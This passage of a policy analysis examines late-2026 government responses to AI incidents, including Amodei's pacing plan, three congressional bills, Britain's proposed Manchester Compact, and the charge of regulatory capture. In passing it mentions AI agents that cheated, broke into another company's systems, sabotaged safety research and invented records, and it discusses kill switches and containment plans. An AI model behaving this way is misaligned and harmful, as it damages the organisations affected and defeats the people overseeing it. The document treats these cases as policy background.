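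Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, gives the details. Frontier laboratories would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators, and the government could block risky training. A laboratory might also wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

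That wait is shorter than the current doubling time for task length and too short for the retailer to buy a new model and finish its trial.

Members of Congress had three major proposals by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in ways that matter for an incident like July's:

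- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. That requirement would not by itself have reached the research model behind most of the break-in, which OpenAI never meant to release.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to outsiders. Both provisions fit the July incident well, but most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

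On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international AI agreement called the "Manchester Compact". Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek the agreement, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law.

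The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. But it has no permanent secretariat, so it lacks anything like the expert staff who drafted the nuclear conventions in 1986. An incident in an American laboratory also gives other governments less reason to act than fallout on their own farmland did.

### The opposition

President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" in September. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China, but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

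David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Big laboratories could benefit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or from helping to define their own duties. OpenAI's narrow definition of an incident gives the charge some support.

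The suspicion is less convincing as a description of the whole effort. A waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one would burden the leading laboratories most, because the others have no such model. The state reporting laws exempt most small companies. Newsom's recommendations would take standard-setting away from companies, and the 1,100 employees had no obvious commercial reason to ask for limits on their own work. The suspicion is a good reason to check what each bill would require and of whom, but a rule can be useful even if the company that asked for it profits.

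### Which failures moved governments

Hardly any of these steps began with an ordinary company's trouble with an AI agent.

| Step | Status on 5 December 2026 | Main cause, as far as the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted in September | Bills already under way before the incidents |
| California's worker-protection laws | Enacted in September | Risks from employers' use of AI |
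| Newsom's September order | In force, mostly a request for advice | Laboratory incidents and feared weapons misuse |
| Wider incident reporting in California | Recommended, with bills drafted | Laboratory incidents |
| Employees' letter and Amodei's plan | Proposals | The pace of AI research |
| Three federal proposals | Not law | Mixed, with some provisions suited to the laboratory incidents |
| Manchester Compact | Planned for 2027 | Fear of AI that improves itself without human direction |

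ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes the exception, a set of laws on AI in ordinary workplaces. But these laws protect employees from the technology and are not a response to agents that delete databases or invent records. Such failures have mostly led to private repairs and voluntary guidance.

This division makes sense. PocketOS's founder could move the backups without a new law, which would have taken longer. Failures like PocketOS's are also scattered across thousands of firms that have no duty to report them. The laboratory incidents, by contrast, involved a few famous companies, came to light within weeks of one another, and seemed to confirm a danger that people had been arguing about for years.

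Cautious companies may still have influenced how seriously politicians took the incidents, since someone who has watched an office agent cheat will find it easier to believe that a laboratory's agent cheated too. No survey or legislative record so far shows that this happened.

### Badly aimed rules and missed chances

A kill switch might not be technically feasible, Kay (2026) warns in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, though it is the kind of remedy that sounds right after an alarming event. A developer can stop models on its own computers, but it cannot switch off copies of a freely downloadable model that other people are running.

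Even at OpenAI, a rule that required only a way to stop the agents would have changed little in June, when staff saw an alert and let the test continue. The rule would also need to make companies name a person who must decide whether to stop a test and keep an up-to-date record of what is running. Such a record might have saved OpenAI days of searching in July. California's November recommendations come closer, since they call for companies to provide verified plans for containing and shutting down their models.

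Another common mistake is to write a rule that covers only accidents like the last one. If California defined a reportable incident as a break-in at another company, developers would report another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but not an agent that sabotaged safety research inside their own laboratory. A very broad definition would bring back the flood of trivial reports, so triage will matter more as the definition widens. Singer and colleagues list how to triage incident reports among the choices California must make early.

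Rules can also go too far. After Three Mile Island, American regulators improved operator training and emergency planning, but the changes made nuclear plants more expensive, and the country approved no new reactors until 2012. The accident was only part of the reason. Utilities had already begun cancelling orders as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly.

Delay may be the more likely failure for AI. Under SB 813, California has until 1 May 2027 to publish how verifiers can apply, nearly ten months after the break-in, and the deadline for starting work under AB 1405 is seven months after that. If the length of task AI can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, laboratories' models will handle tasks more than six times as long as in July 2026 by the first deadline, and about 25 times as long by the second. The DMV took only 22 days to suspend Cruise because it didn't need a new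 law to do so.
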